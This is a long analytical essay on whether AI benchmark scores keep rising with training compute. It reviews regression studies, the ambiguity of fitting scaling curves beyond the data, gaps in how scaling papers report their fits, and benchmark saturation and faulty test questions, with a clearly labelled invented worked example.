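Epoch AI related accuracy directly to log compute. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the answer format. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, which consists of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, though with much more scatter.

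A constant gain in percentage points is a stronger result than a constant gain in log-odds, because accuracy should flatten first. But accuracy can't keep rising at this rate. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on GPQA Diamond, so four more tenfold increases in compute would bring it to 99%, and a fifth would take it past 100%.

The scatter in Epoch AI's data arises because newer models generally beat older ones trained with the same compute, which Epoch AI attributes to better algorithms. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B each took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but they scored 22%, 39% and 58% on MATH Level 5. The 36-point gap between the first and the last is about the gain that the fitted slope predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Since newer models also tend to use more compute, the slopes of 12 and 17 points probably include some of the benefit of better methods.

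The three Llama 3.1 models allow a rough check because Meta trained them on the same text. Epoch AI tested all three on MATH Level 5 under the same settings. The compute ratios in this table come from the parameter counts, and the last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Compute relative to the previous size | Accuracy | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
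| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 22% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8× | 39% | 18 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.8× | 45% | 8 | 0.32 |

In this family the gains shrink on both scales, which is some evidence against the claim of steady returns. But three models are very few, and Meta's largest model may have needed more data.

Epoch AI's regressions also leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them. The omission matters because a bend in the curve would show up first among the strongest models. Adding o1 would also be complicated because it uses a lot of compute when it answers, which the horizontal axis doesn't include.

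### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from everything else that changed. Most of their 809 models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and all date from between October 2022 and March 2025. The leaderboard did not list how much text each model was trained on, so the researchers looked it up by hand. For 16 models, mostly large closed ones, they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. They corrected the MMLU-Pro scores for guessing and excluded ten reasoning models because they could not measure how much compute those models used when answering.

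Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, and the developer explains about 14%. Nearly half the variation is specific to individual models, and the regression does not explain it. Among ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation. Compute is therefore the largest single factor measured, but compute alone still predicts a model's score poorly.

Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of their last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while estimated compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. They divided the gain as follows.

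| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's efficiency compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Efficiency of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain, since 3.7 tenfold increases at 0.79 each add up to 2.9. When the researchers dropped the models with estimated compute, DeepSeek V3 became the top model of the last period, and greater compute was still the largest source of its advantage over Llama 2.

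Mertens and colleagues' headline figure is that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. It comes from splitting the log-odds score of the top model in each period into parts. The part due to compute was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The figure therefore describes two models, though it is easy to misread as the share of variation among frontier models that compute explains.

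The −1.3 in the table deserves more attention than it usually gets. The published coefficients predict a score of about 90% for GPT-4.5, which scored five points lower, while Llama 2 70B scored well above its prediction. A large new model below the fitted curve is what Gwern's definition of diminishing returns requires. But both results can be explained without diminishing returns. The researchers chose Llama 2 because it was the best model of its period, and the best model in any group will usually be above the line. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a third-party estimate, and if the true figure were a quarter of it, the shortfall would disappear.

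A second result in the same paper also suggests that gains are flattening. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models by compute, the gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. The standard errors are 0.24 and 0.12, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Inaccurate compute figures could explain part of it, since random errors in compute make a slope look shallower, and the figures are worst for large closed models. At a slope of 0.47, the extra compute in GPT-4.5 accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gained, so compute would still be the main source of the gain but would no longer explain all of it.

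Returns to compute do not seem to have weakened over time. When the researchers let the slope vary by period, they estimated it at 0.64 in the first, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third. The increases are too small to distinguish from chance, but if returns were generally declining, the slope should have fallen.

Better methods matter far more away from the frontier. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on the corrected MMLU-Pro scale was Google's Flan-UL2, which used 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed the same mark with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute. The reduction is nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, against 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency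 used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Some of this efficiency may come from larger models. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from synthetic text, and if larger models wrote that text, Phi's total leaves out the compute used for those models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of such "teacher" models as part of a company's proprietary technique. This is reasonable when comparing companies, but it understates the compute needed to produce small models trained this way.

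The results for MATH Level 5 are similar. Compute accounted for 75% of the top model's score in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress in methods was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro.

### Thompson on both sides

Neil Thompson co-wrote both this study and the ImageNet study that people cite for the flattening view, and the two conflict less than their reputations suggest. The earlier study also found steady gains from compute. Its only reservation was that the next large gains would probably be too expensive for anyone. In the later study, Mertens and colleagues warn that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if developers can't keep increasing compute. Neither regression shows a plateau, and both papers treat access to compute as the main constraint on the best models.

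The regressions differ on how much compute an improvement takes. On ImageNet, halving the error took nearly 5,000 times as much compute. On MMLU-Pro, halving the error from 50% to 25% is a rise of 1.1 in log-odds, which takes about 25 times as much compute at the overall slope of 0.79, or about 220 times at the slope for large models. The tests and types of model are so different that these figures don't contradict each other, but applying the ImageNet rate to language models would have greatly underestimated their gains on MMLU-Pro.

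The ImageNet study recommended searching for more efficient methods, while Mertens and colleagues concluded that a company or country is unlikely to stay in the lead without better access to compute.

### The best score for a given budget

Most of these regressions estimate the average model's performance, which is an odd way to find out what a training budget can achieve. The average includes thousands of variants that volunteers made from a few open models, and many of those variants perform poorly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They used about 5,000 existing leaderboard results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models.

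Using the best score at each level instead would favor levels with more models, because the best of many attempts is usually higher than the best of a few, even when the models are no better on the whole. In early 2025 the leaderboard held 197 variants of Llama 3 8B and only 10 of Llama 2 70B. A single strange result can also set the maximum. One variant of the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning test where the next-best variant of the same model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but overfitting to the test is an obvious possible explanation.

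The technique for estimating such a boundary is quantile regression. An ordinary regression penalises a curve equally for being too high or too low. Quantile regression uses unequal penalties. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty for the top 2% boundary is

0.98 × r if the model is above the curve, and 0.02 × |r| if it is below

A model ten points above the curve therefore adds as much to the total penalty as 49 models ten points below it. The total is smallest when about 2% of the models are above the curve.

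For the curve itself, Zhang and colleagues chose an S-shape that can never fall:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀C))), with b ≥ 0 and y₀ + L ≤ 1

They divided the leaderboard into four periods from mid-2024 or earlier to March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period, and checked whether about 2% of the next period's models exceeded it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary in later periods |
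|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 70% | Stable |
| GPQA | Hard science questions | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning over several steps | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Rose somewhat at first |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult mathematics | 54% | Rose |

On the four stable tests, the share of models under the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This check mainly detects boundaries that are too low, because a boundary that is far too high has 100% of the models under it and still misses the target by only two points. Zhang and colleagues also compared the penalties, which do increase when a boundary is too high, and these stayed steady on the same four tests.

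A stable boundary indirectly supports the view that compute drives progress. It means that newer methods did not raise the best attainable scores at a fixed compute budget, so developers needed more compute to score higher on those tests. Zhang and colleagues also tested open models released after the leaderboard closed, up to March 2026. Nearly all of them still scored below the old boundaries, except on MATH Level 5, where the improvement came mainly at the high-compute end.

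Their separate analysis of model size supports the same conclusion. By the end of the data, the best 13-billion-parameter models could reach about 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test on which larger models kept a clear advantage. The effect of size on the boundary had grown over time on both tests. Strong mathematics scores from small models do not make compute unimportant, because training a 13-billion-parameter model on enough text can still take a great deal of compute.

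The best scores attainable after refinement rose with compute much more consistently than base models' scores did. Larger base models sometimes scored below smaller ones, but this rarely happened when the best refined versions were compared. Refinement raised scores a lot on mathematics and instruction-following but little on MMLU-Pro. The difference between base and refined scores may explain why a newly trained large model can look disappointing before anyone has refined it.

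Other results in the paper are less favourable. On a small set of closed frontier models, the boundary rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but showed no pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition. On an older leaderboard, extra compute brought little or no gain by the third period on any test except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the age of the tests or to contamination (test questions that have leaked into training data). They also repeated the principal component analysis on their own data and found that only the first component rose clearly with compute, while the second and third were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues had found that the lesser components also generally rose with compute within a model family.

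The choice of curve limits what the study can show about future gains. An S-curve has to level off somewhere, so its flattening at high compute is partly an assumption, and the condition b ≥ 0 rules out a decline. Zhang and colleagues also tested each boundary only over the range of compute that two neighbouring periods shared, so those tests give no evidence about larger models. The base models that appear often on the leaderboard have at most around 72 billion parameters and were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4.5.

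Even within that range, the S-curve predicts only slightly better than a staircase with one constant score for each band of compute. Compared with a flat line that ignores compute, the S-curve reduced the average penalty on the next period's models by 21%, and the staircase reduced it by 20%. The data strongly support a rise in performance with compute but contain hardly any information about the shape of that rise.

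### Predicting later models

A curve fitted to existing models could flatten for larger ones, so these methods need to be tested on models left out of the fit. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the performance of the 30 trained with more. They chose tasks, such as multiplying two-digit numbers or unscrambling words, that other researchers had called "emergent" because small models fail at them and large models seem to succeed suddenly. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because too many of the weaker models could already do them. With many models plotted, the jumps became smooth S-curves, and the equations fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger ones well.

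They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions held. In another test, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) from the scores of much weaker models.

But these successes mostly come from the second equation, which predicts task scores from capability. To predict Llama 3.1 405B's score on one task, Ruan and colleagues needed its scores on other tasks, which nobody has until the model exists. Their predictions from compute alone had much larger errors. Their results are good evidence that progress on some tasks carries over to others, but weaker evidence that the next tenfold increase in compute will bring as much progress as the last.

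Pimpale and colleagues tested compute as a predictor more directly. They ordered 38 models by release date, all with scores on the six benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used, then repeatedly fitted the earlier models and predicted the later ones. They measured the error only on frontier models, those that beat every model with less compute (or every earlier model, when predicting from release date). Some of their methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the main principal component or an Elo rating, which is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers.

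| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error, starting from compute | Typical error, starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the main principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Predicting scores directly from compute with an S-curve gave an error of about 12 points, as large as the gain Epoch AI associates with a tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond. Release date predicted scores better than compute did in both indirect approaches, although a later date does not itself improve a model. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date works because it reflects both compute and better methods. There were few frontier models to test on, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

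The Elo result shows that a trend can be close to a straight line and still predict poorly. Elo ratings have no maximum, and among the frontier models they rose almost linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.91. People who expect continued gains look for this pattern, but the predictions based on Elo were the worst in the table.

Regressions on compute can also predict too little improvement. Pimpale and colleagues note that a forecast from compute within one model family would underestimate future scores because it ignores improvements in methods between families. They based their own forecasts on release dates, partly because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models.

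## The case that the fits cannot decide: how the choice of curve changes the answer

Extending a fitted curve beyond the largest existing model requires assuming a shape for it, and existing scores fit several shapes about equally well. Some researchers therefore think the regressions can't show whether a plateau lies ahead. When Thompson and colleagues replaced a power law with an exponential that fitted about as well, their projected cost for ImageNet rose by a factor of 100,000. Zhang and colleagues found that their S-curve predicted the performance of later models hardly better than a staircase-shaped curve did.

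### Four invented scores

On an invented benchmark, four models trained with 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP score 30%, 50%, 68% and 80%. An analyst could fit a straight line to the percentages, or convert each score to log-odds and fit a straight line to those, which gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Dividing every score by 0.9 before converting it gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90% instead.

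With x as the number of tenfolds above 10^24.5 FLOP, the middle of the data, least squares gives:

straight line: p = 0.57 + 0.168x

ceiling of 100%: ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.32 + 0.75x

ceiling of 90%: ln(p / (0.9 − p)) = 0.68 + 0.92x

| Compute (FLOP) | Invented score | Straight line | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 30% | 31.8% | 31.1% | 29.9% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 48.6% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
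| 10²⁵ | 68% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| 10²⁶ | 80% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 79.9% |
| 10²⁷ | – | 99.0% | 89.9% | 85.7% |
| 10²⁸ | – | 115.8% | 94.9% | 88.2% |

The straight line passes 100% just above 10²⁷ FLOP, so it can't hold beyond that point. Both logistic curves stay below 100% at any compute, and both fit every score to within 1.3 points. But at 10²⁸ FLOP, the curve with a 100% ceiling predicts that the model will get about 5% of the questions wrong, while the curve with a 90% ceiling predicts about 12%. An analyst using the first curve would report steady progress, and one using the second would report that the gains were nearly over.

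The 90% curve goes almost exactly through the points, but this doesn't establish that the ceiling is real, because test scores vary by chance. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or just over 3.5 points for a score of 50% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Misses of about one point are well within that error. Even if the true ceiling were 100%, an analyst free to choose a lower one would improve the fit this much by chance roughly one time in four.

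With more than a thousand questions, the four scores could start to distinguish the two logistic curves if luck with the questions were the only source of error. But scores for models from different developers have other sources of error. Epoch AI's three models with equal training compute were up to 36 points apart on MATH Level 5, and differences that large would hide a one-point gap between the curves however many questions the test had.

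### Why the gain in points shrinks

The 100% curve also explains how gains in percentage points can fall steeply without any loss of progress. Start with the straight line in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

The derivative of the left side with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)). Each unit of x adds b to the log-odds, so the score rises at the rate

dp/dx = b · p(1 − p)

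The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a score of 50%, where it is 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as the score approaches 100%. A curve with a ceiling g instead has the rate b · p(1 − p/g), which reaches zero at g. The local gains below use the slopes from the invented example, 0.75 and 0.92.

| Current score | Points per tenfold, ceiling of 100% | Points per tenfold, ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.8 | 20.4 |
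| 80% | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| 88% | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 0 |
| 95% | 3.6 | out of reach |

These are rates at a single point. Starting from 90%, a full tenfold increase in computing power adds about 5 points rather than 6.8, because the rate falls as computing power grows.

So a model family on the 100% curve would show a drop from 19 points per tenfold increase in computing power to 7 as its score rose from 50% to 90%. Near the top of that curve, the error rate is approximately proportional to C^(−b/ln 10), or C^(−0.33) here, so each tenfold increase removes about half of the remaining errors. This is a power law, the form Thompson and colleagues fitted to ImageNet.

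A ceiling below 100% is easier to see in log-odds. On the 90% curve, the gain in ordinary log-odds per tenfold increase in compute falls from about 0.51 at a score of 80% to 0.17 at a score of 88%, while on the 100% curve it stays at 0.75. The log-odds of the invented scores rise by 0.85, then 0.75, then 0.63. The difference between the first and last of those gains is 0.22, but on a 198-question test its standard error is about 0.31.

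Mertens and colleagues found a much clearer decline among major developers' larger models. A ceiling could produce this decline, but so could poor compute estimates, and their regression can't separate the two.

### Near-equal fits to controlled experiments

Controlled experiments should suffer less from this problem, because one team trains all the models with the same recipe. Yet the two best-known scaling laws behave very differently in the long run. OpenAI's 2020 law for loss against compute is a pure power law that falls towards zero, while the 2022 law from Hoffmann and colleagues levels off at 1.69, their estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody knows directly.

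*A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots both formulas against compute. The curves nearly coincide over part of the range, with losses of about 2.35 and 2.34 at 10²¹ FLOP, and then separate, reaching about 1.05 and 1.74 at 10²⁸. The two teams trained on different text, so their exact losses aren't comparable, but a reader who saw only the range where the curves coincide could not tell which one had a floor.

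Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fixed the formula and measured how much its constants could vary while still fitting the data well. The formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, has five unknown constants (E, A, B, α and β).

Analysts usually choose the values that minimise the average penalty for the difference between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss. No equation gives those values directly, so a program starts from a guess and improves it step by step until it can find no better values nearby. Those values may not be the best overall, so the program repeats the search from many other guesses and keeps the best result.

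Mlodozeniec and Frei applied this procedure to four published sets of training runs. One set, from Apple, has 149 runs with models of 17 million to 17 billion parameters. Mlodozeniec and Frei used 3,125 starting points, with five values for each constant, which is close to the original setting. They then looked for other values of the constants that fitted the data at least as well as the first result, and picked those that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data.

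These equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. A forecast 300 times beyond the data spans about two and a half orders of magnitude, so an uncertainty of between one and two orders of magnitude makes it of little use.

Part of that disagreement comes from poor searching, since many different sets of constants can match a mediocre fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed this with a method that can prove how good the best possible fit is. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss for every training run. The predictions from the lowest and highest constants in a range then bound all the predictions within that range. If even the best fit those bounds allow is worse than one they already have, they discard the range. Otherwise they split it and repeat.

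The standard procedure produced fits with penalties 2% to 180% above the minimum. Using more starting points doesn't guarantee a better result. On the Llama 3 data, 32 starting points gave a better result than 3,125.

Better searching doesn't remove the ambiguity, however. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two curves were both within 1% of the best possible fit, yet their estimates of the compute needed differed by a factor of 74.6. With 149 runs and normally distributed errors, a standard test wouldn't reject the worse curve until the difference in fit reached about 2.6%.

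Mlodozeniec and Frei's ranges describe the most extreme of the good fits, and most good fits may lie closer together. Open Athena, which produced one of the four data sets, titled its report "Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit", so a forecast can turn out well even when the data would have allowed a bad one. But the ranges for the four real data sets may also be too narrow. A search guaranteed to find the most extreme curves, with five constants at that precision, would have taken more compute than Mlodozeniec and Frei had, so they used an ordinary search that could have missed some. They also used only one result per run, although a different random seed would have changed each loss slightly.

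Regressions across developers have a harder job, since they add different recipes and uncertain compute figures to this ambiguity.

### What scaling papers leave out

Readers can check a fit only if its authors explain how they made it. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Forty-five give a numerical scaling law, but only 28 describe how they fitted the curve. Nineteen provide analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or the trained models. Fifteen don't explain how they counted parameters or training operations.

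The experiments are also often small. Among papers that state how many data points they used for each law, most used fewer than 50, and the fewest was 4. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no agreement on how far beyond the data a law remains reliable.

Details that look minor can change the conclusion. OpenAI's 2020 study found that training data should grow more slowly than model size N, in proportion to N^0.74, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate. According to Li and colleagues, Porian and colleagues later traced most of the disagreement to which parameters each team counted, how it raised and lowered the learning rate during training, and other training settings. Porian and colleagues could reproduce either result by changing these settings.

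How a fit penalizes errors also matters. Mlodozeniec and Frei informally observed that measuring errors in the logarithm of the loss gives better forecasts than measuring them in the loss itself. Li and colleagues fitted their own power laws and also found that such choices critically affected the result.

Even the study that made the five-constant formula standard, by Hoffmann and colleagues, had a fitting problem. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data and refitted the formula but could not recover the published constants. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary of the replication, the published constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly, and the reported uncertainty was implausibly small because the search program had stopped too early.

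Hoffmann and colleagues estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data and looking at how much the constants vary. If the fitting program stops before it has moved far from its starting values, the refits will all look alike, and the analyst will think the constants are known more precisely than they are.

Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2025 study by Schaeffer and colleagues which found that some of the original conclusions, including the recommended ratio of data to parameters, are fairly robust to these problems. That ratio helps a developer divide a given budget, and a fit can be good enough for that purpose but still give a poor estimate of where the loss levels off.

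### A formula with more constants

If simple curves disagree beyond the data, a more realistic curve might forecast better. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose one that takes several inputs, such as model size, amount of data, number of training steps and learning rate. On logarithmic axes, it consists of straight sections joined by smooth bends. It has limits for the best and worst possible performance and allows performance to get worse as an input grows.

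That last feature matters because the five-constant formula can't represent some real behavior, such as overfitting. For a fixed amount of data, it predicts that loss always falls as the model grows, but real networks that are very large for their data can learn the particular examples too closely and do worse on new ones.

Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula and several alternatives to part of each data set, then compared how well each predicted the rest. Their formula predicted best on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the training runs from Hoffmann and colleagues, its typical error in predicted loss was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the five-constant formula. On language models trained repeatedly on the same text, its error was 0.8%, compared with about 6% for a formula designed for repeated data.

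But the new formula has many more constants to estimate. With two inputs, one pass through the data and no bends, the full version has about 10 constants, compared with 5 in the usual formula. With three inputs and repeated data, it has about 25, compared with 7 in the rival formula. Each bend adds 3 to 5 more in the three-input version.

A formula with more constants will nearly always match the data it was fitted to more closely, so a close fit to those data would prove nothing. Extra constants give no automatic advantage on held-out data, where they often make predictions worse. To guard against overfitting, Caballero and colleagues also penalised large exponents and chose the number of bends by testing predictions on a validation set. No fitted point exceeded any validation point on every input.

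They also tested simplified versions of their own formula. With enough bends, each could match any continuous curve as closely as the full version, but most predicted worse. This suggests that the improvement comes partly from reasonable assumptions about the curve's shape, not just from the number of constants. On Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, however, one simplified version had an error of 0.44%, against 0.38% for the full formula, and the difference is about the size of the uncertainty in each figure. The case for every extra term is therefore weaker than the case for the full formula over the five-constant one.

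The most relevant result for plateaus comes from a toy task in which a small network shows no visible progress for its first few hundred training steps and then starts to learn. Caballero and colleagues used their formula to simulate this task without noise, as though they could average over infinitely many training runs. Even then, predicting the curve after a bend required fitting points close enough to that bend. If a benchmark curve starts to flatten at 10²⁸ FLOP, results from models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore be no help in predicting it.

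Benchmark regressions rarely have enough data to estimate so many constants. In the invented example, a logistic curve with an unknown floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope already has four constants for four scores, which leaves no data to test the fit. With 10 constants, infinitely many curves would pass exactly through all four scores. Analysts with hundreds of models are better off, but most of those models differ in ways that nobody recorded, so the formula can't account for those differences.

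### Checks that can separate the curves

The most direct check is to fit a curve to the scores of smaller models and use it to predict the scores of larger models left out of the fit. In the invented example, an analyst could leave out the 80% score at 10²⁶ FLOP and fit the curve to the other three.

| Curve fitted to the first three scores | Predicted score at 10²⁶ FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 87.3% | +7.3 points |
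| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 82.8% | +2.8 points |
| Logistic, ceiling of 90% | 79.7% | −0.3 points |

The errors are much further apart than they were when all four scores went into the fit, but a prediction from three noisy scores is itself noisy. On a 198-question test, the standard error is about 5 points for the straight line's prediction and nearly 3 for the held-out score. Even a miss of 7.3 points is only about 1.3 times the combined standard error, so an analyst can rank the curves by their errors on this one model but can't rule any of them out. To do that, the analyst would have to repeat the comparison with many models and benchmarks.

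The held-out models should be the ones with the most compute, not a random selection. Most randomly chosen models will lie between models that the analyst kept, where all the curves agree, so holding them out mainly tests how well a curve interpolates. Including large models in the fit also helps. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from results they collected for 485 pretrained models, and found that larger models were usually more informative.

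Telling the two logistic curves in the example apart would take many new models, all of them large. The curves are 4.2 points apart at 10²⁷ FLOP and 6.7 points apart at 10²⁸. If models with equal compute vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points, separating the curves by two standard errors would take about 23 models at 10²⁷ FLOP, or 9 at 10²⁸, even if the analyst knew both curves exactly. The variation would probably be smaller near the top of the scale, so fewer models would be needed, but few organisations can train even one model of that size.

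Anyone who claims a ceiling should also give an interval for it. If each of the invented scores came from 198 questions, the 95% interval for the ceiling would run from about 80% to 100%. At the lower end, the largest model has already reached its limit, and its score of 80% was slightly high by chance. At the upper end, there is no limit below full marks. Shukla gave no such interval for the 95% asymptote on MMLU-Pro. The analyst also has to make sure that the fitting program finished its search, or the interval may be too narrow, as it was for Hoffmann and colleagues.

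A low ceiling is easier to disprove than a high one. If the true ceiling were 90%, a score of 95% on 198 questions would be about 2.3 standard errors above it, so a single uncontaminated result would be strong evidence against that ceiling. Almost no practical experiment could distinguish a ceiling of 99% from one of 100%, but the difference would have little effect on forecasts.

Analysts comparing types of curve should score them all by prediction error on the same held-out models and include a crude baseline, as Zhang and colleagues did with their staircase. The number of constants then matters less, because a curve with too many usually predicts badly. If two curves predict equally well, the forecast should cover the range between them, which in the invented example is a score of 88% to 95% at 10²⁸ FLOP.

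## Whether the flattening lies in the models or in the tests

Scores on any test with a maximum score must flatten near the top, so a plateau on one benchmark can mean either that models have stopped improving or that the test leaves too little room to show improvement. To distinguish these, researchers can look for faulty questions that prevent a perfect score and compare the same models on harder tests.

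### Questions nobody can get right

Errors in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, limited the scores models could reach. According to Epoch AI, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first version were faulty, as were 40% of those in the harder Tier 4. If models never get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible scores are 57% and 60%.

Epoch AI released a corrected version, and it also rescales the old scores when it combines them with other tests:

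corrected score = (s − f) / (g − f)

Here s is the published score, f is the score from guessing, and g is the highest attainable score. Guessing earns almost no points on FrontierMath, so a published 40% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 40/57, or about 70%.

Faulty questions also distort the log-odds scale. Suppose a model's accuracy on the valid problems rises from 90% to 99%, a gain of 2.4 in log-odds. With a ceiling of 57%, its published score rises only from 51.3% to 56.4%, a gain of 0.2. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 100% would see almost no progress, even though the model had eliminated nine tenths of its mistakes on the valid problems.

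Near the top of the scale, the corrected score is sensitive to the estimated share of faulty problems. A published score of 50% becomes 88% if 43% of the problems are faulty, but 96% if 48% are. The correction also helps only for tests whose questions somebody has checked.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and test material that had leaked into training data. Leaks raise scores while wrong answer keys lower them, and a single test can have both problems. The paper gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. OpenAI reported that some of the test's tasks reject working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant code in training.

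### When the best models become indistinguishable

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart and are also near the highest score the test allows. If the scores are close together but not near that maximum, the benchmark has "stagnated", and the scores of better models may spread out again later.

They measure saturation with the scores of the top five models. For a test with n questions, they calculate

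R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. In the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead of the usual n so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the comparison.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reach 0.9. That count depends heavily on the square root. On a hypothetical test with 10,000 questions, where the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index is 0.78. With the usual standard error, the two-point gap would be almost five times the noise and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (of five). The ranking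 of the benchmarks changed much less (a correlation of 0.92), so it is more trustworthy than the count.

The index also can't show whether a plateau comes from the models or the test, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. If the top scores on the invented test were 20% and 18%, the index would rise to 0.88, although even the best model would fail four questions in five. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that models can cluster at a low score without having solved the task. The index is a poor measure of progress too, since five rival companies can release almost equal models and all release better ones the following year.

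Few of the features they examined clearly delayed saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice also made no clear difference. Multilingual tests seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts held up better than other tests of similar age, and ARC-AGI's visual puzzles still distinguished between models after years of use.

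A benchmark's age and size had the most consistent associations with saturation in a joint regression. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference on its own could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes test size and gives a larger test a lower index for the same gap in scores.

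### Building one scale from many tests

Models that score almost equally on an old test may be far apart on a harder one. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this to put models and tests on a single scale:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, not compute. D is the test's difficulty, and a model with C equal to D scores 50%. The slope α is large when the questions are similar in difficulty, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to answering most of them correctly.

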